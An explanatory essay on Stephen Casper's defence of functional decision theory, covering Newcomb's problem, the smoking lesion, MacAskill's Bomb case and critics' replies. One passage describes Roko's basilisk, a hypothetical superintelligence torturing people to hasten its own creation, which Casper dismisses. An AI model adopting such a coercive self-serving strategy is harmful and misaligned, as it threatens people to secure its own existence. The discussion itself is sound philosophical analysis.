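# Stephen Casper's "Dissolving Confusion around Functional Decision Theory": its argument and its critics

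## What is functional decision theory, and which objections did Casper set out to answer?

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice under which an agent should pick the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results wherever that procedure runs, including in the mind or computer of someone predicting the agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2017) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out the theory in *Functional Decision Theory*. They meant it to replace the two standard theories, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). Under CDT, an agent chooses the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Under EDT, it chooses the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out.

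In January 2020 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, published a short defence of FDT called "Dissolving Confusion around Functional Decision Theory". Casper assumes readers know a handful of thought experiments that decision theorists have argued over for decades, and he relies mostly on two of them.

### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published this problem in 1969. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already forecast the agent's choice, and she put the million in box B if and only if she expected the agent to leave box A. She has since left. The agent can take only box B (one-boxing) or take both boxes (two-boxing).

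People who one-box find the million 99 times in 100, so they average 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. People who two-box always get the $1,000 but find the million only when the predictor is wrong, so they average $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. More generally, if the predictor is right with probability *p*, one-boxers average *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxers average $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000, so one-boxers average more whenever *p* is above 0.5005.

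Two-boxers know these figures and think they are irrelevant. If the million is already in the box, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking one yields $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both yields $1,000 and taking one yields nothing. Two-boxing yields $1,000 more in each case, and nothing the agent does now can change which case it is in. A two-boxer who goes home with $1,000 can fairly reply that the million was never there to take. On this view, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to the causal decision theorist James Joyce, the predictor rewards irrationality, and the rational agent is simply unlucky in its circumstances.

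Yudkowsky and Soares answer that anyone can invent a problem that rewards a silly theory. Their example is always picking the option that comes first alphabetically, which does well if a predictor pays exactly the people who follow that rule. They argue that Newcomb's predictor is different because she pays for the choice, regardless of how the agent reached it.

### The smoking lesion

The average winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers do not settle which choice is better, because picking whichever choice goes along with good outcomes is a poor policy. A second case, from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, shows why. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause lung cancer. Instead, an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. An agent cannot tell whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth 1,000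 units of utility to her, and avoiding the cancer is worth 1,000,000.

Smokers in this world die of cancer more often than abstainers. An agent who goes by the correlation will count each extra percentage point of lesion risk as a loss of 9,800 units (0.01 × 0.98 × 1,000,000), so she will abstain if smokers are even slightly more than a tenth of a percentage point likelier than abstainers to have the lesion. But abstaining doesn't change her risk of cancer, which is 99% if she has the lesion and 1% if she doesn't. She gives up 1,000 units and lowers only her estimate of that risk.

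Most people who work on these problems accept that she should smoke. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) uses the lesion as its running example because the case is relatively uncontroversial, unlike Newcomb's problem. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) finds apparently universal agreement with CDT's verdict, at least where the lesion works by affecting the agent's desires.

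Some defenders of EDT also agree that the agent should smoke, and deny that their theory conflicts with this. According to the "tickle defence", the agent can feel her own craving, and once she has taken it into account, smoking gives her no further evidence about whether she has the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that the agent smokes under this version of EDT, but the same version two-boxes in Newcomb's problem.

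*Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Benjamin Levinstein and Soares (2020), presents a harder case for EDT. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends her a letter if and only if either there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on reading it, or there are termites and she won't pay. Once she has the letter, paying would be good news, because it would mean that the house has no termites, so an EDT agent pays. But people who pay such blackmailers have termites exactly as often as people who refuse.

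### The three theories on the two cases

The theories share a skeleton. Each scores an act *a* by going through the possible states of the world *s*, weighting the utility *u* of the result by a probability, and adding up. They differ over which probability to use:

- EDT: *U*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*s* | *a*) × *u*(*a*, *s*)
- CDT: *U*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*s* | do(*a*)) × *u*(*a*, *s*)
- FDT, in its simplest form: *U*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*s* | do(my decision procedure outputs *a*)) × *u*(*a*, *s*)

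The upright bar in the EDT formula means "given that", so the formula uses the probability of a state given that I learn I did *a*. The "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation and means intervening to set the act, which changes the act's effects but not its causes. In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent therefore gives the million a 99% chance if it one-boxes and a 1% chance if it two-boxes. A CDT agent gives the million the same chance either way, so it two-boxes for the extra $1,000. An FDT agent intervenes on the output of its decision procedure. The predictor's forecast changes with that output, so the agent again assigns 99% and 1%. In the lesion problem, it reasons as a CDT agent would, because the output does not affect whether it has the lesion.

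| Theory | What the agent asks | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Which act of mine causes the best outcome? | Take both boxes | Smoke |
| EDT | Which act of mine would be the best news? | Take one box | Abstain |
| FDT | Which output of my decision procedure leads to the best outcome? | Take one box | Smoke |

The combination in the last row, one-boxing and smoking, is FDT's main appeal. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two early defenders of CDT, had argued that no rational agent could consistently do both, because the two problems have the same structure. In each, something outside the agent's control has settled who gets the million, and the agent then decides whether to accept a sure thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a thought experiment about promises. A CDT agent would accept a binding commitment to one-box if it were offered before the predictor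 made her forecast, but would decline a binding commitment not to smoke, since that would do nothing for its health. So even by CDT's own standards, the two problems differ in some way that matters to a decision.

*When to take one box, when to take two* addresses the same gap from the opposite direction, using a sequence of four problems: one with a lesion that affects desire, one with a lesion that affects which decision rule a person uses, a Newcomb problem with one prediction for all participants, and the standard Newcomb problem. Anyone who agrees with CDT on the first problem but not the last has to say where in the sequence they start to disagree.

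### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares say the difference is that the predictor has a model of the agent and the lesion does not. They illustrate this with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Someone who types 6288 + 1048 into one and reads 7336 can be nearly sure what the other will show for the same sum, although neither machine affects the other and their designs may differ. This is because both compute the same function, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of two such physical systems "subjunctively depends" on that function. A cosmic ray might upset one of the calculators, or a predictor's model of an agent might have flaws, but such errors weaken the dependence without removing it.

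The clearest example with people is a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins. Two agents who reason in exactly the same way sit in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000; if both defect, each receives $1,000; if only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent defects because its choice has no effect on its twin's. The twin does the same, so each gets $1,000. An FDT agent cooperates because it recognizes that the same reasoning will produce the same choice in both rooms. On this account, Newcomb's problem is similar because the predictor has a rough model of the agent's reasoning.

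It is easy to say when two calculators compute the same function, but much harder for agents and predictors. Applying the FDT formula requires an answer, because it involves working out how the world would differ if a fixed mathematical procedure gave a different output from the one it actually gives. Pearl showed how to infer causes from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for this kind of dependence, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe the task as "perhaps the largest open problem" for their theory. The LessWrong writer jessicata (2026), in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, quotes that admission and argues that the problem is not well posed, which would leave FDT without a definition.

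### Casper's essay and the critique behind it

Casper posted his essay on 5 January 2020 on LessWrong, the rationalist community's discussion site, where FDT has most of its supporters. He thought these supporters explained the theory nearly as badly as its opponents did. He wrote for readers who already understood FDT well and referred others to the 2017 paper and an earlier post of his own.

Casper's paper responds to a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI alignment. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Will MacAskill (2019) tried to explain why academic philosophers thought so little of a theory that rationalists took very seriously. MacAskill, a philosopher best known for helping to found effective altruism, wrote the post in September 2019 at the suggestion of the researcher Carl Shulman and apologised that it was sloppier than a philosophy paper. He objected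 that FDT makes bizarre recommendations, that it fails to one-box in most versions of Newcomb's problem, that its recommendations change discontinuously after tiny changes to the world, that it is deeply indeterminate, and that its supporters say it gets the most utility without having a clear standard of success.

Casper addressed the first two of these directly. To answer the first, he discussed MacAskill's Bomb case, in which an agent following FDT should take a box that it can see contains a bomb. He also set out to refute a complaint he had encountered among defenders of CDT, that FDT assumes causes can act backwards in time. His answers are based on two principles. The first is that decision theory is about what source code an agent should be running, where "source code" means whatever fixed procedure turns the agent's situation into a choice. The second is that a prediction depends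 on an agent to the extent that it relies on correlations that a different choice of source code could not break.

### The theory's standing among philosophers

Before Casper wrote his paper, Wolfgang Schwarz had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT for a philosophy journal. He recommended that the journal accept a resubmission with major revisions. The paper had already been through one round of revision, and the editors rejected it. Schwarz does not normally publish his referee reports, but he published the substance of this one in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018).

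Schwarz doesn't accept FDT, but his criticisms of the paper are separate from his reasons for doubting the theory. He thinks FDT's advice is "insane" in several cases, such as when it tells a blackmail victim to refuse to pay $1 once to escape ruin, but he concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. He wrote that the paper made a significant point but was unclear about what the agent should suppose when weighing an option, and that it gave no method for working out probabilities on a mathematically impossible supposition. It also overlooked closely related theories in work by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier, and it treated CDT and EDT as known failures, although defenders of each deny that the supposed counterexamples succeed. He thought a few more rounds of revision could have made it publishable.

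Levinstein and Soares did get a different paper published in May 2020, four months after Casper's essay, in the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the discipline's leading journals. They begin with new counterexamples to CDT and EDT, then present FDT as the theory that handles both sets. Their manuscript makes no progress on the point that had troubled Schwarz most. They write that a full statement of FDT needs an account of logically impossible suppositions and of similarity between algorithms, and they leave both to future work.

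Publication seems to have won FDT few converts. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) says that "literally zero" academic decision theorists accept it. The essay's first version made an exception for Levinstein, but its author then learned that Levinstein does not accept FDT either. Bentham's Bulldog treats this near-unanimity as evidence against FDT in its own right, since the experts have examined the theory and explained in print what is wrong with it.

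A commenter on LessWrong objected that the picture is fifteen years out of date. The commenter wrote that many of the most accomplished philosophers now do some of their work at AI companies and independent research organisations, and that "a significant chunk of them accept some flavor of FDT". The comment names none of them, and Bentham's Bulldog cites no survey, so the size of the minority is unknown, though it is probably not quite zero. In a reply on the Alignment Forum, someone who described themselves as "just barely" a published decision theorist offered to be counted as a supporter, though of a rebuilt version of the theory that avoids the disputed definitions.

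## Does the theory assume that causes can act backwards in time?

Someone who one-boxes in Newcomb's problem gives up $1,000, even though the predictor has already either put money in box B or left it empty. Critics of FDT conclude that its followers must think a choice made now can fill a box in the past. Casper thinks these critics have misread the theory, and he partly blames supporters, including Yudkowsky and Soares, for explaining it in terms of choices.

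### Source code as a common cause

Casper agrees with much of what causal decision theorists believe. He accepts that, for someone who follows causal decision theory (CDT), Newcomb's problem is just like the smoking lesion. If the predictor expected this person to take both boxes, box B is empty, and taking both is the best remaining option. The person's mistake was being a CDT agent in the first place. Casper argues that if a predictor can forecast an agent this accurately, the agent is executing its source code rather than making free choices in the usual sense, so the useful question is which source code to run.

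That question can be answered without any cause acting backwards in time. Suppose a designer writes a program on Monday, a perfect predictor reads it and fills the boxes on Tuesday, and the program chooses on Wednesday. If the designer writes a program that one-boxes, the predictor puts the million in box B and the program collects it. A program that two-boxes would collect only $1,000. A designer who follows CDT will therefore write the one-boxing program, and nothing the program does on Wednesday affects what the predictor did on Tuesday.

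Casper contrasts two causal diagrams. In the one that critics attribute to FDT, an arrow runs from the choice back to the earlier prediction. In his own, arrows run from the source code to both the prediction and the choice. The prediction and the choice match because they share a cause, which he calls "nothing special whatsoever". On this account, FDT amounts to using CDT to select source code instead of acts, and Casper wishes it had been named "meta-causal".

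But Casper's diagram has the same shape as the one for the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, so a common cause can't distinguish the two problems. They differ because a designer can select the source code, while nobody can select the lesion. Casper's argument therefore works only if it makes sense to think of agents as selecting their code.

His picture also covers fewer cases than the original theory. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that humans and aliens on opposite sides of the universe could build calculators that always agree, even if the two species had no relevant history in common. Two species could also arrive at the same decision theory independently. In the prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, a CDT designer who programs both prisoners would make them cooperate. But if the prisoners came to think alike independently, rewriting one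 doesn't affect the other, so a CDT designer in charge of only one would make it defect. An FDT agent cooperates in both cases.

### FDT as a search over programs

In June 2026 the AI researcher Beren Millidge published a version of FDT that makes Casper's idea more exact. Millidge treats the whole situation as a computer program, the environment, which takes the agent's policy as its input and returns the agent's winnings. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest return:

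*Policy*\* = argmax *Env*(*Policy*)

Shortened, his program for Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor looks like this:

```
def newcomb(policy):
    prediction = policy()
    box_b = 1_000_000 if prediction == "onebox" else 0
    choice = policy()
    return box_b if choice == "onebox" else box_b + 1_000
```

The program calls the policy twice, once for the prediction and once for the choice. It returns $1,000,000 with a one-boxing policy and $1,000 with a two-boxing policy. The prediction and the choice are linked because both come from the same function, so nothing in the code has to run backwards.

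Millidge represents CDT by adding a line after the policy has made its choice:

```
    choice = intervention()
```

This line overwrites the choice but leaves the prediction unchanged. An agent with a one-boxing policy could use the intervention to take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. Millidge compares this to a cosmic ray that strikes a one-boxer's hardware at the last moment and makes it take both boxes. He says CDT would be the right theory if agents could override their own policies in a way the predictor couldn't foresee, but FDT is right if they can only act as their policies dictate. He therefore thinks the two sides disagree about how the world works, and that Newcomb's problem isn't a paradox about rationality.

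Causal decision theorists needn't accept this description of their view. Schwarz objected to a similar one in the 2017 paper, which says that CDT agents imagine their act changing while their decision function stays the same. "Who says that?" he asked. When he considers what would happen if someone took one box, he imagines that the person's decision function outputs one-boxing. If the predictor is fallible, she may simply have been wrong about that person, in which case nothing was overridden.

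The program also assumes that the predictor runs the agent's own policy. If she predicts in some other way, such as by studying the agent's past behaviour, the programmer has to decide whether the line of code for her prediction should call the policy at all.

### Supposing the impossible

Casper's reading has one large advantage over the original theory, which is that it doesn't require an agent to suppose something impossible. In the original theory, an FDT agent that one-boxes must still consider two-boxing, so it has to suppose that its decision function gives an output it can't give, which is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 doesn't equal 7336.

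Schwarz knows of no good model for supposing that FDT gives an output it doesn't actually give. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a contradiction. If the agent supposes that FDT recommends two-boxing when it doesn't, it can derive that the second box would be empty, that it would contain a million dollars and that it would contain a round square. Probabilities don't help, because an agent who remains certain of basic arithmetic is committed to rejecting the supposition. If it makes the supposition anyway, its beliefs no longer form a classical probability function. It is also unclear how much else should change. Schwarz asks whether the agent can vary FDT's output in one problem while holding fixed FDT's different output in another. If not, it might choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

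MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, also declined to say that the probabilities FDT requires have a clear meaning, and pointed readers to an argument that they cannot exist. Bentham's Bulldog takes the objection furthest. Unless a predictor runs an exact copy of the agent, she uses a different algorithm. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is no fact of the matter about what her algorithm would output in a logically impossible world where the agent's algorithm behaved differently. If so, FDT gives no verdict even on the standard Newcomb problem.

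Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. Someone who commented on MacAskill's draft added that researchers have made progress on this with logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims without being certain of everything that follows from what one knows. A reply to Bentham's Bulldog argues that an agent doesn't yet know its own output while it is deliberating, so it can assume an output and see what follows. These points help explain how an agent could reason about its options, but they don't establish that there is a right answer about what other algorithms would do.

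A designer choosing between two programs avoids the problem because both programs could exist and each has a definite output. Schwarz had suggested something similar on his blog, where he asked why an FDT agent shouldn't just suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". Such agents are possible, so this is an ordinary supposition.

Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar change and rejected it. They imagined an agent that compares how well it would do with each of a list of other decision functions, then copies the best. The predictor has modelled the agent's actual decision function, which is the one making the comparison. To keep the prediction consistent with the act, the agent must suppose that this function behaves like one on the list, which is again impossible. Casper's designer avoids this problem because the predictor hasn't looked yet and will read whichever program the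 designer has installed. Casper's interpretation of the theory therefore avoids impossible suppositions only if the selection comes before the prediction.

### What chooses the code?

A commenter on Casper's essay asked how anyone could choose their own source code. If agents can do this, CDT and EDT agents will also choose code that does well in Newcomb's problem, and FDT has no advantage. If an agent's existing code makes the choice, some earlier code must have chosen that code, and so on without end. Another commenter thought it made no sense to ask what code an agent "should" run, since the answer is already in the code.

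In the comments, Casper said that people can treat an agent as an object whose behaviour follows from its state and surroundings, or take a purposive view and ask what kinds of agents to be or to design. He thinks both views are necessary. Someone drafting a summary for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, liked his principles but noted that humans don't control their source code. Casper answered that humans can adopt new habits and ways of thinking, and that the remaining difficulties were technical. This answer works well for a designer, who stands outside the program and has reasons of her own, but less well for someone who first hears about Newcomb's problem while looking at the boxes.

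Other readers answered the regress by denying that anyone chooses source code. They said the code is fixed, and an agent decides only what sort of code it turns out to be. If the agent picks one box, its code was one-boxing code all along. The commenter who had raised the regress replied that this describes any choice in a deterministic world, and that EDT can accommodate it just as well. The answer stops the regress, but fixed code has only one output in a given situation, so weighing the alternative means supposing something impossible, which Casper's account had avoided.

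A commenter raised a different worry, that CDT undermines trust in its own advice if it recommends adopting another theory. Casper replied, "I don't especially care," and added that no sensible theory always recommends itself, because someone could set out to punish the people who use it. The commenter offered a fuller answer, in which people start with CDT, find that it recommends replacing itself while FDT doesn't, and keep revising their views until they are consistent. The commenter admitted that someone who held different assumptions fixed might reach a different conclusion.

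Some causal decision theorists reach a different conclusion. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept that rational agents can be inconsistent over time. On this view, it can be rational to install a one-boxing program on Monday but not to one-box on Wednesday. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to reserve "rational" for procedures that the best theory of action endorses. CDT fails by that standard, which is awkward for Casper because he relies on CDT to choose the code.

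### When does the choice happen?

The most damaging objection is that whether a CDT agent would rewrite itself as a one-boxer depends on when it gets the chance. Before the prediction, it would make the change. After the prediction, it would reason that the boxes are already full or empty and that no rewriting can change that, so it would keep code that two-boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares generalize this, saying that under CDT an agent should stop using CDT in future problems but keep using it in any that are already under way. FDT's supporters call the resulting program "Son-of-CDT". Unlike an FDT agent, it still takes both boxes when the prediction was made before the program was written.

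Casper asks which code an agent would want "to enter a Newcombian game with", which assumes that the code can be chosen before any predictor has examined the agent. But a CDT agent already standing in front of the boxes has no reason to care which code would have been best to install earlier. The commenter who had worried about self-undermining made much the same point, asking why anyone inside the universe should care what an imaginary decision-maker outside it would choose.

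A long comment under the essay rejects Casper's principle on behalf of logical decision theory (LDT), the family that includes FDT. An introductory page, *logical decision theories*, sums up the approach as "Decide as though you determine the logical output of your decision algorithm." According to the comment, this means that an LDT agent chooses the output of its fixed algorithm, not the algorithm itself.

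The comment's example leaves no time to install anything. A reliable being surprises you with an offer. You will receive $1,000,000 if the state of the universe one minute ago logically implied that you would raise your hand now. Separately, someone will pay you $1,000 if you keep your hand still. A CDT agent keeps its hand still because it can influence whether it gets the $1,000 but not what state the universe was in a minute ago. An LDT agent raises its hand and gets the $1,000,000.

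This is a purer case than Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxers can point to the possibility of leaving with $1,001,000, which happens when the predictor makes a mistake. No equivalent outcome is possible here, because you can't keep your hand still if the past implied that you would raise it. A designer who had programmed you last week, knowing that the offer might come, would have made you raise your hand, using only ordinary causation. You can't do the same, because you have only just heard the offer.

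In the comment's terms, an LDT agent "controls" a fact about the past without changing or causing it. The fact was always true, and it was true because of what the agent's algorithm outputs. This isn't backward causation, though a critic may find it almost as strange. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT has the same problem. In a deterministic world an agent can take only one action, yet an agent following CDT imagines taking others and picks the best. They argue that any principled reason to deny that FDT agents control the output of their decision function would also show that CDT agents don't control their actions.

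Defenders of FDT can therefore answer the charge of backward causation in two ways. Casper's answer uses only familiar causes, but it yields FDT's recommendations only when someone selects the code in advance. The answer in the comment also covers surprise offers, but it requires impossible suppositions that Casper's does not.

### Rewards and punishments for the code itself

Casper saw that the best code to run depends on who might read it. In a case he calls Mind Police, a powerful agent reads another agent's source code and destroys it if it uses a particular decision theory. If that theory is FDT, an FDT agent that could overwrite its code before the police arrive would be better off doing so, but Casper finds it unclear whether it would. He suggests dividing theories into "static" ones, which never overwrite themselves, and "autoupdatable" ones, which might. Having an autoupdatable theory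 doesn't guarantee safety, because the police could decide to destroy agents with those theories too.

The long comment uses a similar character, Alpha, to show the problem with asking only which code to run. Alpha sends agents to heaven if their code works by picking the first option in alphabetical order, and punishes agents who make the same choice by any other method. An LDT agent would agree that "Alphabetizing Decision Theory" is the most useful algorithm to have when facing Alpha, but would still consider it irrational. Casper's principle, taken literally, rules out that second judgement, because if decision theory is only about what source code to run, the alphabetical program is the correct theory in Alpha's world.

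FDT's supporters usually set such cases aside. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in it, and they claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in fair problems. They admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely, and give the example of a game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of a certain FDT agent. The outcome depends only on behaviour, but that agent always loses and a CDT agent might win.

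Less far-fetched predictors can cause problems too. Another commenter imagined one who strands people in the desert, then offers to rescue them in return for a 10% tithe every year. She leaves CDT agents alone, because they would stop paying once they were safe. A second predictor looks for people who are already stranded and rescues those who will pay. An agent who keeps such promises risks being stranded by the first predictor but can be rescued by the second, so the best code depends on how common each kind is. An FDT agent that recognised the trap would refuse to pay, but that gives the first predictor a reason to disguise herself. Casper replied that, given the right framework, this was a hard technical question about probabilities and no longer a philosophical one. Even so, an agent who accepts his first principle has to know a good deal about its world before concluding that it should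 run FDT.

Casper also uses his causal reading to dismiss Roko's basilisk, the idea that a future superintelligence might torture everyone who hadn't helped create it, as a strategy to bring about its own creation sooner. He argues that it couldn't carry out this strategy, because it has no control over its source code and didn't exist before someone wrote that code. This follows if dependence must be causal, because people's fears about the machine come before its code. Someone who accepts the comment's account of control over past facts would need a different argument against the basilisk, for example that nobody today can predict the machine well enough for its choice to matter.

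## Should an agent take a box that it can see holds a bomb?

In Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't know whether box B is full. Decision theorists also discuss a version in which both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees their contents before choosing. If it sees a million dollars in box B and takes only that box, it gives up the $1,000 in the other box even though the million is already there.

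### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

As Yudkowsky and Soares set up the problem, the predictor fills box B if and only if she expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. She is again right 99% of the time. CDT and EDT both say to take both boxes, because that yields $1,000 more whether the agent sees a full box or an empty one. EDT recommended one-boxing in the original problem because that choice was evidence that box B was full, but an agent who can see into the box already knows whether it is. The predictor expects CDT and EDT agents to take both boxes, so she usually leaves box B empty, and they average $11,000. One-boxers often ask two-boxers "Why ain'cha rich?", and *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) raises that question against both theories here.

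An FDT agent who sees that box B is full asks what would happen if her decision procedure responded to a full box B by taking only that box. The predictor would foresee this 99% of the time, and she would collect the million. The other 1% of the time, she would find box B empty and take both boxes for $1,000. She would average $990,010 this way, compared with $11,000 if her procedure responded to a full box B by taking both, so she takes only box B. If she sees that box B is empty, she takes both boxes. The predictor considered only what she would do on seeing a full box B, so her response to an empty one doesn't affect the prediction.

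The one-boxing comes from a feature of FDT called updatelessness. An updateless agent judges each possible response by how well it would have done on average before she saw anything. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* gives the example of someone who sees the million, wishes she had committed to one-boxing, and acts as if she had. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) points out that updateless versions of CDT and EDT would also one-box. Updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT, makes the idea explicit. It considers policies, which are rules for what to do given each possible observation, and chooses the one that was best in expectation before any observation.

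### MacAskill's Bomb case

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes a case in which you must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left holds a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of you to predict your choice, and put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right and nothing there if she predicted Left. She errs only once in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right, so the bomb is in Left. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

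The last few details rule out any benefit to your reputation or in later problems. CDT and EDT both recommend taking Right. FDT recommends taking Left because if your procedure had output Left, the simulation would have done the same, so there would be no bomb and you would save $100.

MacAskill finds this harder to believe than even the worst recommendations of the other two theories. He says it violates his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, that an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of what each act would bring her should choose the act with the highest payoff. He answers the objection that careful reasoners are never completely certain of facts about the world by saying that a very similar principle would cover near-certainty.

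### The cost before and after seeing the bomb

Casper thinks the case is vague because it doesn't specify whether the simulation behaves exactly as you do, what the predictor knew about you, or which group of people the error rate covers. The group matters because if almost everyone takes Right, a predictor who always guesses Right will have an excellent record, but she will put a bomb in front of every person who takes Left.

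To remove the vagueness, Casper assumes that your source code was written long ago, that the predictor understood it and simulated it faithfully, and that you are still running it unaltered. He says the case then has the same structure as the transparent-box game, with the bomb in place of the missing money, and asks which code you would want to be running when you enter it.

Let *V* be the value of your life in dollars. Code that takes Left kills you only if the predictor makes a mistake, so its average cost is 10⁻²⁴ × *V*. Code that takes Right will almost certainly face a bomb and pay $100. The two costs are equal when *V* is $10²⁶, and this is why Casper recommends FDT's code to anyone who doesn't value their life at more than "100 trillion trillion dollars". For someone who values it at $10 million, the code that takes Left costs a hundred-quadrillionth of a dollar. (An early commenter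 thought Casper had mixed up left and right in places, but his figure makes sense only if the FDT agent takes Left.)

Once you have seen the bomb, the same payoffs give a very different result:

| When you work out the cost | Cost of Left | Cost of Right | Left is better if your life is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | 10⁻²⁴ × *V* | About $100 | Less than $10²⁶ |
| After seeing the bomb | *V* | $100 | Less than $100 |

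The two sides disagree about which row of this table determines the rational choice, but they can agree on every number in it. Casper even says that the best code will make "the suboptimal decision" in the rare cases where the predictor is wrong.

Abram Demski, a supporter of FDT who had commented on MacAskill's draft, defends the first row. Demski thinks that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind some way that agents predictably come to face it. The description of Bomb implies that an agent who takes Left has a one in a trillion trillion chance of seeing a bomb there, so Demski thinks it is fair to judge agents by how they do across all the ways the story could have gone. An agent who objects after seeing the bomb is like a gambler who accepts a bet at excellent odds, loses, and then calls the bet irrational.

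But the gambler has already lost the money, whereas you can still avoid the bomb for $100. A LessWrong commenter made a similar point by adapting an argument for one-boxing. One-boxers sometimes say that nobody has to reason as CDT does, and that you can just take box B and be rich. The commenter wrote that you can likewise just take Right and not burn to death.

FDT's supporters can answer with Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver who is good at predicting people finds you dying in the desert, and will take you to the city only if she expects you to pay her $1,000 when you get there. Once you are in the city, you are safe and paying will only cost you money, so by Guaranteed Payoffs you should keep the money. But people who follow that principle tend to die in the desert. One commenter thought it inconsistent to pay the driver but take Right in Bomb. The hitchhiker pays when the prediction was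 correct, and survives because of it, while someone who takes the bomb does so only when the predictor has made a mistake. This difference may explain why the cases feel so different, but paying the driver and taking the bomb both violate Guaranteed Payoffs.

In real life, anyone who had always intended to take Left and then saw a bomb there should suspect that they had been misinformed about the predictor. FDT can allow for this by recommending Right if, for example, you value your life at $10 million and think beforehand that there is more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a bomb being in Left whatever you do. FDT recommends taking Left and burning to death only because MacAskill stipulates a predictor far more reliable than anyone could reasonably believe in.

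### Does the simulation see a bomb?

A commenter under MacAskill's post pointed out that the case doesn't specify what the simulation sees. Suppose it sees an empty Left box. It will take Left, because Left is free and harmless. If you now see a bomb, the predictor must have made a mistake, and your response to the bomb played no part in her prediction. You should therefore take Right, and the commenter says that UDT agrees. For the same reason, an FDT agent takes both transparent boxes when box B is empty. Casper's answer therefore needs the further assumption that the simulation also sees a bomb.

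On that assumption, the commenter argues, you can't tell whether you are the real person or the simulation. If you care only about yourself, this gives you a reason to take Right. If you are the simulation, you will end as soon as you choose, so your choice makes no difference to you, and if you are the real person, taking Left will kill you. UDT can't reach this answer because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". It requires you to care about your copies as much as yourself. The commenter thought this was a real problem when applying the theory to humans, who plausibly have such selfish values, but not for an AI that someone could build without them.

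Another commenter replied that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. The first commenter agreed, but didn't know how to answer a selfish person who pointed out that she hadn't bound herself. Others questioned whether a predictor needs to run a conscious simulation. Bentham's Bulldog stipulates that the simulated algorithm isn't conscious, in which case you know you aren't the simulation. That removes the selfish argument based on uncertainty about who you are, but also one of the more intuitive arguments for Left, that you might be the simulation whose choice decides whether there will be a bomb.

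### What it means to get the most utility

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that agents who follow it get more utility. MacAskill complains that this claim has no fixed meaning. Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes seem to mean the utility that FDT agents get over their lives, sometimes the average utility from facing one problem repeatedly, and sometimes the utility an agent would get in possible worlds other than her own. He thinks they mostly want to know which decision procedure would serve an agent best over a lifetime.

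MacAskill distinguishes the question of which decision procedure is best from the question of which acts are right. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but players do better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. He takes CDT and EDT to be theories about which acts are right, so a theory about the best procedure doesn't really compete with them. The best procedure also depends on the world, since someone might punish FDT's followers, as in Casper's Mind Police case. MacAskill suspects that no real person would do best by always calculating expected utilities, under any of the three theories.

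MacAskill proposes applying CDT to everything. Under this "Global CDT", the right act, character, rule or disposition is the one with the best expected effects. It can be right to defect in a prisoner's dilemma and also right to be the sort of person who cooperates, for example if other people can tell what sort of person you are. In Bomb, someone who holds this view could say that you should have become a person who takes Left, but that you should now take Right.

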